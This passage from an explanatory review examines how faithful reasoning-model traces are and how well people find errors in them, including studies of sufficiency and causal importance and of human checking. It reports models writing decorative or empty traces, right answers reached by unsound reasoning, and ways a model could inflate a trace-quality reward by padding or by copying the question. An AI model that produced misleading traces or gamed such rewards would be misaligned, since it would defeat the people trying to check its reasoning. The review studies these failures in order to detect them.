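| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From another problem | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| Every quantity computed | 86.5% | 75.3% | 68.7% |
| None | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

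The models trained on scrambled or unrelated traces never wrote a valid one. On a mixture of mostly short problems with up to 15 operations, the model trained on unrelated traces still got 82% right, while the model with no traces got 88%. The traces written by the first model looked like derivations but did not improve its accuracy. Two runs of the same recipe can differ by 10 points, so small differences like this one mean little.

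The scrambled traces, by contrast, helped. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, accuracy on the 15-operation problems was three times as high as with no trace. In one response, the model writes a scrambled block and then an orderly sentence stating that T = B = 13. A reader cannot tell where the value of B came from without working it out from the problem.

Training examples also determined how many unnecessary quantities the traces included. The model trained on traces that computed every quantity included an average of 2.45 unnecessary ones on 15-operation problems, while the main model included almost none. A short trace without unnecessary steps may therefore reflect the style of a model's training data rather than a well-planned solution.

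### Gaps a reader can fill and gaps a reader cannot

A competent reader can supply the subtraction missing from "4 × 12 = 48, so 30 remain", because the problem and the previous step determine it. Someone who knows that a stationary point of a convex function is its minimum can also fill the gap in the competition solution from DeepSeek's training data. A miracle step leaves a gap that readers can't fill this way. Nothing before x = 1003 leads to that value, so a reader has to solve the problem independently to confirm it.

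The boundary depends on what the reader knows. A reader who fills a gap may supply good reasoning where the model had none. This can happen when a strong model grades a trace for coverage.

The iGSM program rejects any trace that skips a required quantity, even one that a reader could compute in a moment, so it does not distinguish the two kinds of omission. In one published example, the model skipped a quantity equal to zero and wrote the wrong symbol in its place, but still used zero in the calculation. Because each problem fully determines its answer, a reader could in principle repair any omission in these traces by redoing the work.

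### Testing whether a trace leads to its answer

Yu and colleagues used two measures that do not require checking each step. One, *sufficiency*, tests whether the trace alone points to an answer. They deleted the final answer wherever it appeared in the trace, then asked GPT-4o-mini to follow the reasoning to a result twice, once with the question and once without it. The trace scored 1 if both attempts gave the same answer and 0 otherwise.

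*Causal importance* measures how much the model's own answer depends on the trace:

C = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here pₖ is the probability that the model gives its final answer after only the first k of the T tokens in the trace, and p_T is the probability after all of them. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A score near zero means the model would have given the same answer without the trace.

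The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 tasks, including puzzles, geometry and operations on grids of numbers. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell in 63% of cases where the gain was smaller. After training, the model typically responded to a small sudoku by only restating the rules and writing that it would deduce the missing numbers. A Llama model trained on another kind of number puzzle ended up writing "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its instructions.

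These traces were empty because the model could answer without them. Yu and colleagues trained a second set of models to answer immediately. Compared with these, the models that reasoned first scored about 5 points lower on average on tasks where sufficiency and causal importance had both ended below 0.15, and 18 points higher on the other tasks. On the hard MATH problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, and causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51.

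A trace can have high sufficiency even when steps are missing, because a capable verifier can fill small gaps. The measure therefore mainly detects omissions that the verifier cannot repair from the trace alone. A person usually has the question as well, so they can repair some of these omissions. For example, one trace in the paper contains only an instruction to find the nearest zero to each cell in a grid and calculate the distance. The verifier cannot get an answer because it does not have the grid. A person with the grid could do the whole calculation, but the trace would save them hardly any work.

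The verifier also does not check whether the steps are true. The triangle trace would probably score well on sufficiency, since anyone who follows it gets 4.5.

### Two remedies and their accuracy

As a first remedy, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on good traces before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these traces as if teaching a student. The experiment used eight tasks on which sufficiency and causal importance had both been close to zero. Without the examples, sufficiency ended below 0.1 and accuracy at about 30%. Sufficiency ended between about 0.45 and 0.5 with only 2 or 8 examples, and reached 0.65 with 64 and 0.75 with 512. Causal importance rose from about 0.05 to 0.4 with either 64 or 512 examples. Accuracy also rose, to between 50% and 63% with more examples.

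The other remedy, which needs no example traces, adds either the sufficiency score or the causal importance score to the outcome reward. Training on one score generally raised the other too, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with outcome rewards alone. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its trace, but the improvement remained when the researchers removed any paraphrase of the question and measured again.

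Some of the resulting traces still contain plain errors. In one, a model trained with the sufficiency reward must find the fewest swaps needed to make a string of ones and zeros alternate. It calculates that each of the two possible patterns needs 10 swaps, then concludes that the minimum is −1 because the two counts are equal. A reader can at least see where this argument fails, which is impossible with a trace that only restates the task.

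### From small models to frontier models

The largest model in the two main studies has 7 billion parameters. It ended with higher sufficiency on more tasks than the smaller models did in Yu and colleagues' experiments, although its causal importance stayed near zero on some tasks. Frontier models can answer many more questions without written reasoning, so empty or decorative traces may persist on easy questions even if they become rarer on hard ones. Puduppully and colleagues say that extrapolating directly from their small synthetic models to frontier systems is unwarranted.

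Evidence from non-synthetic problems also supports the link with difficulty. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a 2024 collection of solutions with labeled errors, in which invalid solutions with right answers reached 51.8% on olympiad-level problems.

Mang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for stronger models. They tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 questions and counted the right answers that had unsound solutions. There were 4 of 29 for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. These rates are probably higher than on ordinary problems, because the researchers picked questions on which every right answer from their own small model was unsound. The samples are also small, so GPT-5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 32%. OpenAI withholds the raw traces of GPT-5 and o4-mini, so the figures for those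 two models must describe the solutions they wrote for the user, which one would expect to be tidier than the traces.

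## How well people find errors in model reasoning

Programs and language models did most of the checking in the studies described so far. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 showed model reasoning to people instead. Participants had to say whether the reasoning contained an error in three of these studies, and mainly gave ratings in the other two.

A person checking a solution can miss an error, or notice that something is wrong but blame the wrong step. Identifying the step where an error occurs is called *localization*. A *false alarm* is a report of an error in a solution that has none. A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a person who calls every solution wrong will catch every error but also reject every sound solution.

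### How people rate R1's traces

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 people to rate reasoning about questions of timing. Each question came with a passage of facts, and the model had to work out which fact held at the same time as another. The researchers recruited 25 people for each of four kinds of text:

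- raw traces from DeepSeek-R1
- summaries of those traces in under 100 words, written by GPT-4o-mini
- explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing R1's trace and answer
- short, correct traces that a program produced by extracting the relevant facts

Every participant saw the same five questions with their answers and rated the reasoning on a scale from 1 to 5. They also answered questions from a standard workload survey. The table shows some of the results. Higher scores are better in the first two rows and worse in the last two.

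| Rating | R1 trace | Summary | Explanation | Program's trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Saw no major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

(The paper calls these figures medians, but ratings in whole numbers would rarely produce a median such as 3.46, so they are probably averages. Its introduction also gives the number of participants as 125, while the abstract and the description of the study say 100.)

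Participants in the study rated R1's traces the least readable and found them the most tiring to read. This is the most direct evidence that ordinary readers dislike raw traces, and it agrees with what DeepSeek's researchers wrote about R1-Zero. But participants didn't have to find mistakes. A reader might catch the error in an exhausting trace, or enjoy a summary that leaves the error out.

People rated the summaries much better than the full traces for having no gaps, even though a summary of under 100 words has to omit most of a long trace. They were probably judging whether the text flowed, because a reader who has only the summary cannot see what it leaves out. Such ratings are some evidence of how readable a text is, but very little evidence of how much of the reasoning it covers.

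Bhambri and colleagues also used the four kinds of text as training data. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 3,798 questions and tested them on 950 others. Training on R1's traces led to the highest accuracy for every model except Qwen3-8B. The program's correct traces, which people had liked best, led to lower accuracy than the summaries and explanations did.

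Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces only to improve models and write separate explanations for users. Their results show that the text people prefer can differ from the text that trains a small model best, but not that a useful trace has to be unpleasant to read. R1's traces were also longer than the other texts, and a model that imitates them does more working before it answers. A fairer comparison would include traces that are as long and detailed as R1's but well organized. The study also fine-tuned models to imitate finished examples, so it cannot show how readability affects the performance of a model trained by reinforcement learning.

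### Finding planted errors in grade-school solutions

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured whether people could find errors. They recruited 129 undergraduates at two American universities and excluded four who answered implausibly fast or slowly. The remaining 125 each checked ten solutions to grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. Participants marked each solution correct or incorrect and, if it was incorrect, typed the number of the faulty step.

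The solutions were short, with four to seven steps. One problem was to find the area in square feet of a bathroom floor 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, with 6-inch tiles. Solving it requires converting the side lengths from 60 and 120 inches to 5 and 10 feet, then multiplying them. Each participant saw ten solutions. Nine contained a planted error, each of a different type, such as a wrong calculation, an incorrect unit conversion, a missing step or a number that did not match the problem.

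The researchers assigned each participant to one of four displays. The first was plain text, and the second showed the same text one step at a time, with buttons for moving back and forth. The third presented the steps as lines of simplified computer code, and the fourth drew them as a graph in which arrows connected each quantity to the ones calculated from it. The last three also had a panel with the problem and a summary of its key numbers, and used the same color for a quantity wherever it appeared.

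| Display | Correct verdicts | Faulty step named | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

People who used the graph correctly judged about one more solution in ten than people who read plain text. People did significantly better with all three interactive displays than with plain text, and the differences among the three were not significant.

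Zhou and colleagues report the percentage of correct verdicts as an error detection rate, but this figure includes verdicts on the one sound solution that each participant saw. Because nine solutions in ten were wrong, a participant who marked all of them incorrect without reading would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any display. A display could therefore improve the score just by making people more suspicious. The localization results are better evidence of a real benefit, since suspicion alone would not help anyone find the wrong step. Participants scored 19 points higher on localization with the graph than with plain text.

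The saving in time is much less certain. Time per solution varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 41 seconds for both plain text and the graph, and did not differ significantly between any two displays. The paper also reports the same overall test statistic for verdicts, localization and time, which is very unlikely to be right for all three. The main findings do not depend on that statistic, because the comparisons between pairs of displays have their own.

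Even with plain text, readers missed or misidentified a third of the faulty steps. The readers were undergraduates who had all taken mathematics beyond high school. They had no time limit and could have solved any of the problems themselves.

### Plain steps against plans and subproblems

In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, participants did far better with plain text. The researchers had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, logic and factual research, using six prompts that each produced a different form of reasoning. From 140 candidate problems, they kept 27 on which all six forms reached the right answer. For the error-finding task, they used nine of these and planted a single error in some of the solutions, either a wrong calculation or a false premise.

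The 50 participants were students who had heard about the study in class. Each saw one problem in all six forms, some of which contained an error. For each form, they named a faulty step, answered that there was no error, or said they could not tell.

- *Direct answer:* GPT-5 received the question with no request for reasoning.
- *Plain steps:* the prompt asked it to think step by step.
- *Steps with a vote:* GPT-5 solved the problem five times, and participants saw how far the solutions agreed.
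- *Plan-and-Solve:* GPT-5 listed the relevant quantities and made a plan before carrying it out.
- *Least-to-Most:* it split the problem into smaller questions and answered them in order.
- *Buffer of Thoughts:* it adapted a general template from a library of earlier solutions.

| Form | Noticed an error | Named the right step | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 |
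| Plain steps | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 |
| Steps with a vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 |
| Least-to-Most | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 |

A "could not tell" response counts as noticing an error if the solution contained one, and as a false alarm if it did not. The middle column covers only cases where a participant picked a step in a solution that contained an error.

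Students located errors 95.5% of the time when the reasoning was written as plain steps, with a false-alarm rate of 7.7%. With Plan-and-Solve, they located errors 57.1% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 19.2%. Yet when the students chose the most helpful form overall, Plan-and-Solve got the most votes, with 13, while plain steps and Least-to-Most got 11 each. Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer forms that do not help them check the reasoning.

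The raw counts support only part of this. The gap between plain steps (21 of 22) and Plan-and-Solve (12 of 21) would rarely arise by chance if the responses were independent, although a large gap is more likely when the two forms compared are near the extremes of six. The difference in false alarms is only three responses and could easily be luck. The students were partly right to vote Least-to-Most the best form for finding where the reasoning went wrong, since its localization rate of 90.5% was second only to that of plain steps.

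People noticed the error in at least 91% of the faulty solutions in every form. The rate may be this high partly because each participant saw the same problem six times. Someone who had just read a correct solution could spot a faulty one by noticing a changed number, without checking any reasoning. A user who reads a single trace can't make that comparison. Randomizing the order of the forms makes the comparison among them fairer, but it does not correct any inflation in the overall detection rate.

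Participants also had trouble identifying the role of each step, even in solutions with only a handful of steps. On other problems, Lim and colleagues asked which step mattered most to the answer and which one introduced an important supporting fact. They measured agreement among participants on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance. For plain steps, agreement was 0.30 on the most important step and 0.07 on the supporting one. A person has to know what a step relies on to check it, and these readers agreed on that only slightly more than chance would predict.

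### Why the two studies disagree about structure

Zhou and colleagues found that structure helped people locate errors, while Lim and colleagues got their best result from the plainest reasoning. The results probably differ mainly because the studies added structure in different ways. Zhou and colleagues kept the content of each solution the same and changed how they presented it. Lim and colleagues changed the prompt, so GPT-5 wrote a different text each time, and they acknowledge that differences in wording, length and detail may account for some of their results.

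In the pencil problem, a plain solution begins with 4 × 12 = 48. A Plan-and-Solve solution might first list the quantities, including the 12 pencils per box, then describe the plan, and then multiply. If someone plants an error by changing the 12 to a 14, the false number appears in the longer solution's list and again in its multiplication. A reader who reports the multiplication has noticed the error but named the wrong step. This would explain why participants noticed errors about as often with Plan-and-Solve as with plain steps but located far fewer of them. Lim and colleagues did not test this explanation.

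The interactive displays added no such text, but they added several checking aids at once. One version kept ordinary sentences and added only colors, buttons and a panel showing the problem. It raised error localization from 66.1% to 79.3%, about two thirds of the way to the graph version's 85.2%. Much of the gain may therefore have come from being able to look up a number quickly, and relatively little from drawing the reasoning as a graph.

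Localization accuracy for plain text was 66.1% in Zhou and colleagues' study and 95.5% in Lim and colleagues', a larger difference than any between displays within either study. The higher figure excludes solutions in which participants noticed no error or could not name a step. Counting these as failures lowers it to 87.5% (21 of 24). The remaining gap may come from Lim and colleagues' use of repeated problems, somewhat shorter solutions, and only two types of error, compared with nine in Zhou and colleagues' study.

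Lim and colleagues' results also don't get steadily worse as structure increases. Least-to-Most, which explicitly divides a problem, did almost as well as plain steps, while the form with a vote consists of ordinary steps and had a localization rate of only 73.2%. Together, the two studies suggest that making each step's inputs easy to find helps readers, but adding more text to check may not. The evidence on added text comes from about two dozen faulty solutions per form.

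### Missing steps and agreement with the answer

Both experiments planted errors mostly by changing existing text. To notice a missing step, a reader has to realize that something should be there. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice missing steps, using 800 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant judged only one example, so nobody could learn what kind of error to expect.

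Participants evaluated a model's reasoning about everyday morality. They saw a picture, a sentence describing the situation, the model's step-by-step reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behavior was acceptable. They first answered whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

The researchers began with reasoning that two people had checked for errors and left a quarter of the examples mostly unchanged. In the others, they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and edited the surrounding text to hide the gap, rewrote a sentence so that it contradicted the rest, or added a plausible detail that was in neither the picture nor the description. In half of the examples, the model's verdict disagreed with the answer in the benchmark that the situations came from. The table shows how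 many participants reported an error.

| Planted error | All examples | Verdict matched the benchmark | Verdict went against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

Participants missed about three in five of the omissions, roughly twice the share they missed of the other errors. Park and colleagues point out that some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating. That is often reasonable in a moral argument, and it makes the figure hard to apply to mathematics, where a gap is easier to define. The result is still a concern for anyone who relies on reading to check a model's reasoning, because models trained on outcome rewards can leave out steps and still earn the full reward.

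People reported more errors when the verdict went against the benchmark, presumably because more of them disagreed with it. Park and colleagues describe the link between agreement and error reports as a decline in scrutiny. But people also reported more errors in sound arguments. When the verdict matched the benchmark, they reported an error in 31% of the incomplete arguments and 4% of the sound ones, a difference of 27 points. When the verdict went against the benchmark, they reported an error in 27% of the sound arguments, and the difference was 21 points. These participants were therefore readier to report an error, but no better at telling incomplete arguments from sound ones.

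Some of those false alarms may have been justified, because an argument for a wrong verdict must have a weak point, even if it has no gap, contradiction or invented fact.

Participants were less likely to report an error when they agreed with the verdict (correlation −0.29 across all 800 responses). This could be because agreement makes people careless, or because finding an error gave them a reason to reject the verdict, since they answered the question about errors first. Stronger evidence comes from the random assignment of verdicts, which shows that the verdict affects what people report about the reasoning. A user checking a solution to a problem may likewise think the steps are sound because the answer is about the size they expected.

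A confident tone had a smaller effect. Park and colleagues added words such as "clearly" and "definitely" to some arguments and words such as "might" to others. Participants reported errors in 40.5% of the confident versions, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 50.4% of the hedged ones. These averages appear to include arguments with no planted error, so part of the difference could come from fewer false alarms on the confident versions. Reasoning models often produce a hedged trace and then a confident solution for the user, so the comparison is still relevant to them.

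The researchers also gave the task to six models that can read images, and omissions were again the hardest errors to detect. A checking model's results depended heavily on its instructions. It detected 31% of the omissions when asked a general question about errors and 79% when the prompt described the possible types of error, with false alarms at 20% in both cases. A prompt to look specifically for omissions raised detection to 90%, but the model then wrongly flagged half of the sound arguments. Park and colleagues gave people only the general question, so it is unknown whether better instructions would help them as much.

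### A tool for reading long traces

Only one of the five studies had people look for errors in long traces that still included their wrong turns. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan et al., 2026) describes ReasonDiag, a program that marks suspicious steps in a trace and draws the connections between them.

In a survey, nine experienced users of reasoning models reviewed an example trace containing errors. Three complained that such traces were too long or lacked a summary. Four could not connect conclusions to their premises, particularly where the model had corrected itself or branched off. Users also looked for errors in different ways. One began by checking whether the model's plan was reasonable, another went straight to the key assumptions and results, and a third searched the repetitive passages.

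ReasonDiag splits a trace into sentences and uses a language model to label each sentence's role and identify its premises. It looks up factual claims on the web. For logical claims, it translates the sentence and its premises into formal logic, then checks the inference with a solver, a program that tests whether logical statements are consistent. The display marks flagged steps in red and shows which later steps depend on them.

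The researchers tested the automatic part of ReasonDiag on 13 traces with a total of 2,030 sentences. A pool of ten people, mostly doctoral students, labeled the errors in the 1,171 sentences that made a checkable claim and settled their disagreements by discussion. ReasonDiag found 80.1% of these errors on average, but only 30.6% of the sentences it flagged contained an error. In the trace with the most checkable sentences, 154, it found every error, but only about one in 20 of the sentences it flagged contained one. A simpler prompt to GPT-5 found 65.8% of the errors on average, and 43.2% of the sentences it flagged contained an error.

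Chen and colleagues preferred to catch more errors, even if that meant extra flags, because a user can dismiss a false flag but is unlikely to find an unmarked error in a long trace. Many false flags also come in groups, since a program that wrongly rejects an early step tends to reject the steps that depend on it. A user can deal with the whole group by checking the early step.

Sixteen people then used ReasonDiag on two traces in sessions of about 50 minutes. One trace had 97 steps and solved an arithmetic problem digit by digit. A mathematics student selected the final answer, saw that it depended on a flagged step, and followed the connections back to the source of the error. There, the model had written that it must borrow one from the thousands digit but had not reduced that digit in the calculation. She also saw that the model had reached an impossible digit, 10, and had gone back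 several times to adjust earlier digits.

The other trace was R1's attempt at a question about the New York Yankees baseball player with the most walks in 1977. A machine-learning student noticed that R1 first gave a statistic from memory, with phrases such as "but I'm not sure", and later used the same number as an established fact without having looked anything up in between. A reader who began at the later statement would have no sign that the number was a guess. The student also noticed that R1 collected facts about another player, Roy White, and then moved on without making the comparison.

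Participants gave ReasonDiag an average rating of 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors and 6.00 for judging whether an answer was correct. One said that finding the cause of an error still took a fair amount of reasoning. The paper claims that the tool helps more than reading plain text, but no group in the sessions read plain text. The results are ratings and examples, which do not measure how many errors people found, how many flags they wrongly accepted, or how they would have done without the flags. The students in Lim and colleagues' study preferred Plan-and-Solve, which is a reason not to treat such ratings as evidence of better checking.

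The human labels for the 13 traces also do not measure how well people find errors. The researchers used the final labels as the standard for judging ReasonDiag, so any incorrect sentence that all the labelers missed would count as correct.

### From four steps to thousands of tokens

The solutions in Lim and colleagues' study averaged 3.79 steps, and those in Zhou and colleagues' had at most seven. By comparison, the mathematical traces in DeepSeek's fine-tuning data averaged 6,094 tokens. The rough calculations that follow illustrate what this difference means for a reader, but they are based on assumptions, not measurements.

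If a token averages 0.75 words and a person reads 240 words a minute, 6,094 tokens are about 4,570 words and take about 19 minutes to read once. Both assumptions are generous for mathematics, which is full of symbols and which few people read as fast as ordinary prose.

Checking a solution takes longer than reading it. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the students who read plain text spent 64.7 seconds on a solution of four to seven steps, or 9 to 16 seconds per step. At that pace, a 200-step trace would take 31 to 54 minutes to check, assuming later steps take no longer than earlier ones.

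Wrong answers, which the 6,094-token average excludes, would also tend to take the longest to check. *ShorterBetter* (2025) compares right and wrong responses to the same problems from two small models trained on R1's output. The wrong responses were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other, which would take another 17 or 18 minutes to read at the assumed speed. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found a stronger link between length and wrong answers in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models trained by imitation. The link held even for responses far below the length limit.

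False alarms build up with length too. Suppose that a careful reader wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps and that each judgment is independent of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm in a sound solution of n steps is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

At an assumed false-alarm rate of 1% per step, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 4% over 4 steps and 87% over 200 steps. The assumed 1% may be too low. If the 7.7% false-alarm rate for plain steps in Lim and colleagues' study arose in the same way over about four steps, the rate per step would be about 2%, and the chance over 200 steps would be 98%. But the 7.7% comes from only 2 of 26 responses, so the true rate could be much lower or higher.

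The formula also assumes, for simplicity, that false alarms on different steps are independent. A reader who misunderstands a piece of notation may object to ten steps in one trace and none in the next, which would make the chance of at least one false alarm lower than the formula gives. A careful reader would also recheck a step before rejecting the whole solution, so many of the false alarms would take time to resolve but not lead to a wrong verdict. But in a trace with 199 sound steps and one bad one, readers would raise about two false alarms on average, so a reader who caught the real error would typically have two other objections to rule out.

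Long traces can also contain mistakes that the model later corrects. A planted error in a short solution is never corrected, so a reader who finds it knows the solution is flawed. The labelers of Chen and colleagues' 13 traces counted corrected mistakes as errors, which makes sense for diagnosing a trace, but a user cannot decide from those labels alone whether to accept the answer. Participants in the short-solution experiments did not have to disregard abandoned attempts.

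Roytburg and colleagues found that small models detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, and the same may be true of people. How well people find errors also depends on what they know. Undergraduates can check a solution to a grade-school problem by solving the problem themselves, but few people can do that with mathematical olympiad problems, which are the ones for which they would most need the trace.

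Some of these differences may help readers find errors. A long trace often repeats its calculations, which gives a reader more than one chance to notice a mistake, and it may include explicit doubts about a step. To measure the net effect, researchers would have to take real traces with known errors, vary their length or the amount of backtracking, and record which errors people catch, where they locate them and how often they object to sound reasoning. A limited search in October 2026 found no study that did this. In prover–verifier training, which teaches a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow, people did timed checks of written solutions instead of raw traces.

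## What it costs to train for one language, a readable style or shorter traces

A developer can train a reasoning model to write more readable traces, but rewarding anything besides right answers may make the model less accurate. DeepSeek accepted that risk to make R1 more readable than its predecessor, R1-Zero. It rewarded R1 for keeping to one language and fine-tuned it on rewritten example traces. Other researchers have since measured how such changes affect accuracy, mostly in much smaller models.

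### The language-consistency reward

For R1, DeepSeek kept R1-Zero's two rewards and added a third, the share of words in the trace that are in the target language. For a problem with a known answer, the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* amounts to

R = R_accuracy + R_format + N_target / N

where N is the number of words in the trace and N_target is the number in the target language. The table leaves out the format reward, which adds the same amount to every trace that uses the tags properly.

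| Trace | Accuracy | Language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, 10% foreign words | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong answer, one language | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right answer, one language, rambling and repetitive | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The rambling trace gets the full 2.0 because the language term depends only on the language of each word. Padding can even raise the score. A 100-word trace with 10 foreign words gets 0.90 for language, and adding 100 words of filler in the target language raises this to 0.95.

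Mixing languages can still increase the expected value of this reward. For example, it would do so if using 10% foreign words made a right answer more than 10 percentage points more likely.

On problems that the model always solves, however, GRPO greatly amplifies small differences in the language term. Suppose four responses are all correct, three of them in one language and the fourth with 10% foreign words, so that their rewards are 2, 2, 2 and 1.9. GRPO gives the first three an advantage of 0.58 and the fourth −1.73, the same as for a wrong answer among three right ones in the pencil problem. The advantages would be the same with only 1% foreign words, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap.

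Training can therefore discourage a stray English term as strongly as a wrong answer, although such terms hardly trouble a bilingual reader.

### DeepSeek's test of the reward

DeepSeek tested the effect of this reward on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same cold-start examples as R1. The language consistency of the model's traces stayed stable during reinforcement learning with the reward but declined steadily without it. With the reward, accuracy was comparable on the mathematics benchmark and slightly worse on the coding benchmark.

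The paper plots these results as curves but doesn't state the size of the coding loss or explain why coding suffered and mathematics did not. Later papers sometimes describe the finding too broadly. DeepSeek ran the comparison on the small distilled model and saw a loss only in coding, but Li and colleagues write that discouraging language mixing in DeepSeek-R1 lowered its accuracy.

DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer readable text. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) defends that choice for Greek and argues that, for Greek users, the trace is the product and an English trace is a defect. This view is reasonable when the user has to check the working, but a user who only wants the answer loses accuracy and gains little.

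### Forcing one language on a finished model

Researchers can also impose a language on a model after training. Li and colleagues did this during decoding, when the model picks each token, by removing all tokens of the unwanted language from the vocabulary. With Chinese prompts, accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 points, a net loss of 28 correct answers out of 500. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0017).

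Li and colleagues suggest that the same restriction helped on the Chinese college entrance examination because it stopped the model from switching to English. They think the model is better at such questions in Chinese, since it probably met them mostly in Chinese during training. Neither result shows how much training a model to prefer one language would hurt its performance, because these models had no practice working under the restriction. A model that is about to write "undefined" and can't has to find another way to continue.

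A gentler method is to write the opening words of the trace for the model. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models on mathematics and science questions in 11 languages. Just asking a model to reason in a given language often failed. The 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 almost always reasoned in English when asked for French, and the full R1 had the same problem. When asked to reason in Japanese about Japanese questions, the distilled model produced 80% of its traces in Chinese.

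The researchers then began each trace with a sentence, in the requested language, stating that the model would think in that language. The table shows results for four of the models with and without this sentence, averaged over the languages. MGSM is a set of grade-school problems.

| Model | Requested language used, AIME | Accuracy, AIME | Accuracy, GPQA | Accuracy, MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 7B | 48.5% → 90.7% | 17.4% → 8.3% | 25.5% → 19.2% | 50.5% → 48.9% |
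| R1-distilled 14B | 40.9% → 95.9% | 27.2% → 14.4% | 40.5% → 29.1% | 68.1% → 63.9% |
| R1-distilled 32B | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% | 40.3% → 33.4% | 70.2% → 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | 32.9% → 95.8% | 44.8% → 29.6% | 53.6% → 39.8% | 75.4% → 71.9% |

Accuracy fell slightly on grade-school problems and sharply on competition mathematics. Qi and colleagues write that the loss shrinks as models grow, but on AIME this is only roughly true, and only when the loss is measured as a share of each model's correct answers. The 7B and 14B distilled models lost about half of their correct answers, and the 32B model lost a third. In percentage points, the 14B model lost more than the 7B model, and Skywork's 32B model lost more than its 7B model.

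Part of the loss may come from the experiment's limit of about 16,400 tokens per response. Text in Telugu or Bengali usually takes more tokens than the same content in English, so a trace forced into one of these languages is more likely to hit the limit before it reaches an answer. GPT-4o-mini translated most of the questions, and any mistranslation would add to the errors in every condition.

Brief fine-tuning had a similar effect. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to translate R1's solutions to mathematics problems, then trained the 7B distilled model on 100 translated examples in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. After training, the model used Thai and Telugu almost every time they were requested and Japanese about 80% of the time, but its accuracy fell on every test set. Training on 250 examples recovered very little of the loss. So few examples probably can't teach a model to reason well in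 a language, even though they can teach it to use that language.

Two papers found performance losses of different sizes when they made models reason in a particular language without training them to do so. In *LANG* (2026), prompting a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model raised the share of traces in the right language from 23.3% to 85.1% on a mathematics benchmark, but accuracy dropped by 11.3%. In *MET* (2026), forcing a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason about moral questions in the user's language lowered scores by only 2.17 points on average. Both papers report that their proposed training methods ease the trade-off.

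### Training a model to reason in the reader's language

*GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of longer training. The researchers trained nine models with up to 8 billion parameters for 500 steps on automatically generated puzzles, using prompts in 11 languages. They rewarded some versions for reasoning in English and others for reasoning in the language of the prompt.

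Unlike DeepSeek's reward, theirs gives credit for language only when the answer is correct. A correct answer earns 1 point, and the response can then earn another half point for language and half a point for format. A wrong answer in perfect Swahili earns nothing, whereas under DeepSeek's reward it would outscore a wrong answer in mixed Swahili and English. On a problem that the model never solves, DeepSeek's language reward still shapes the traces, but this study's has no effect.

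After training, models rewarded for using the prompt's language did so in 94.9% of responses. Models rewarded for using English were more accurate by an average of 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model. The gap was largest for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili and smaller for French, Chinese, Japanese and German. These average gaps are far smaller than the double-digit losses in some of Qi and colleagues' results, which suggests that much of the accuracy lost when a model is forced to use a language comes from a lack of training in reasoning in that language.

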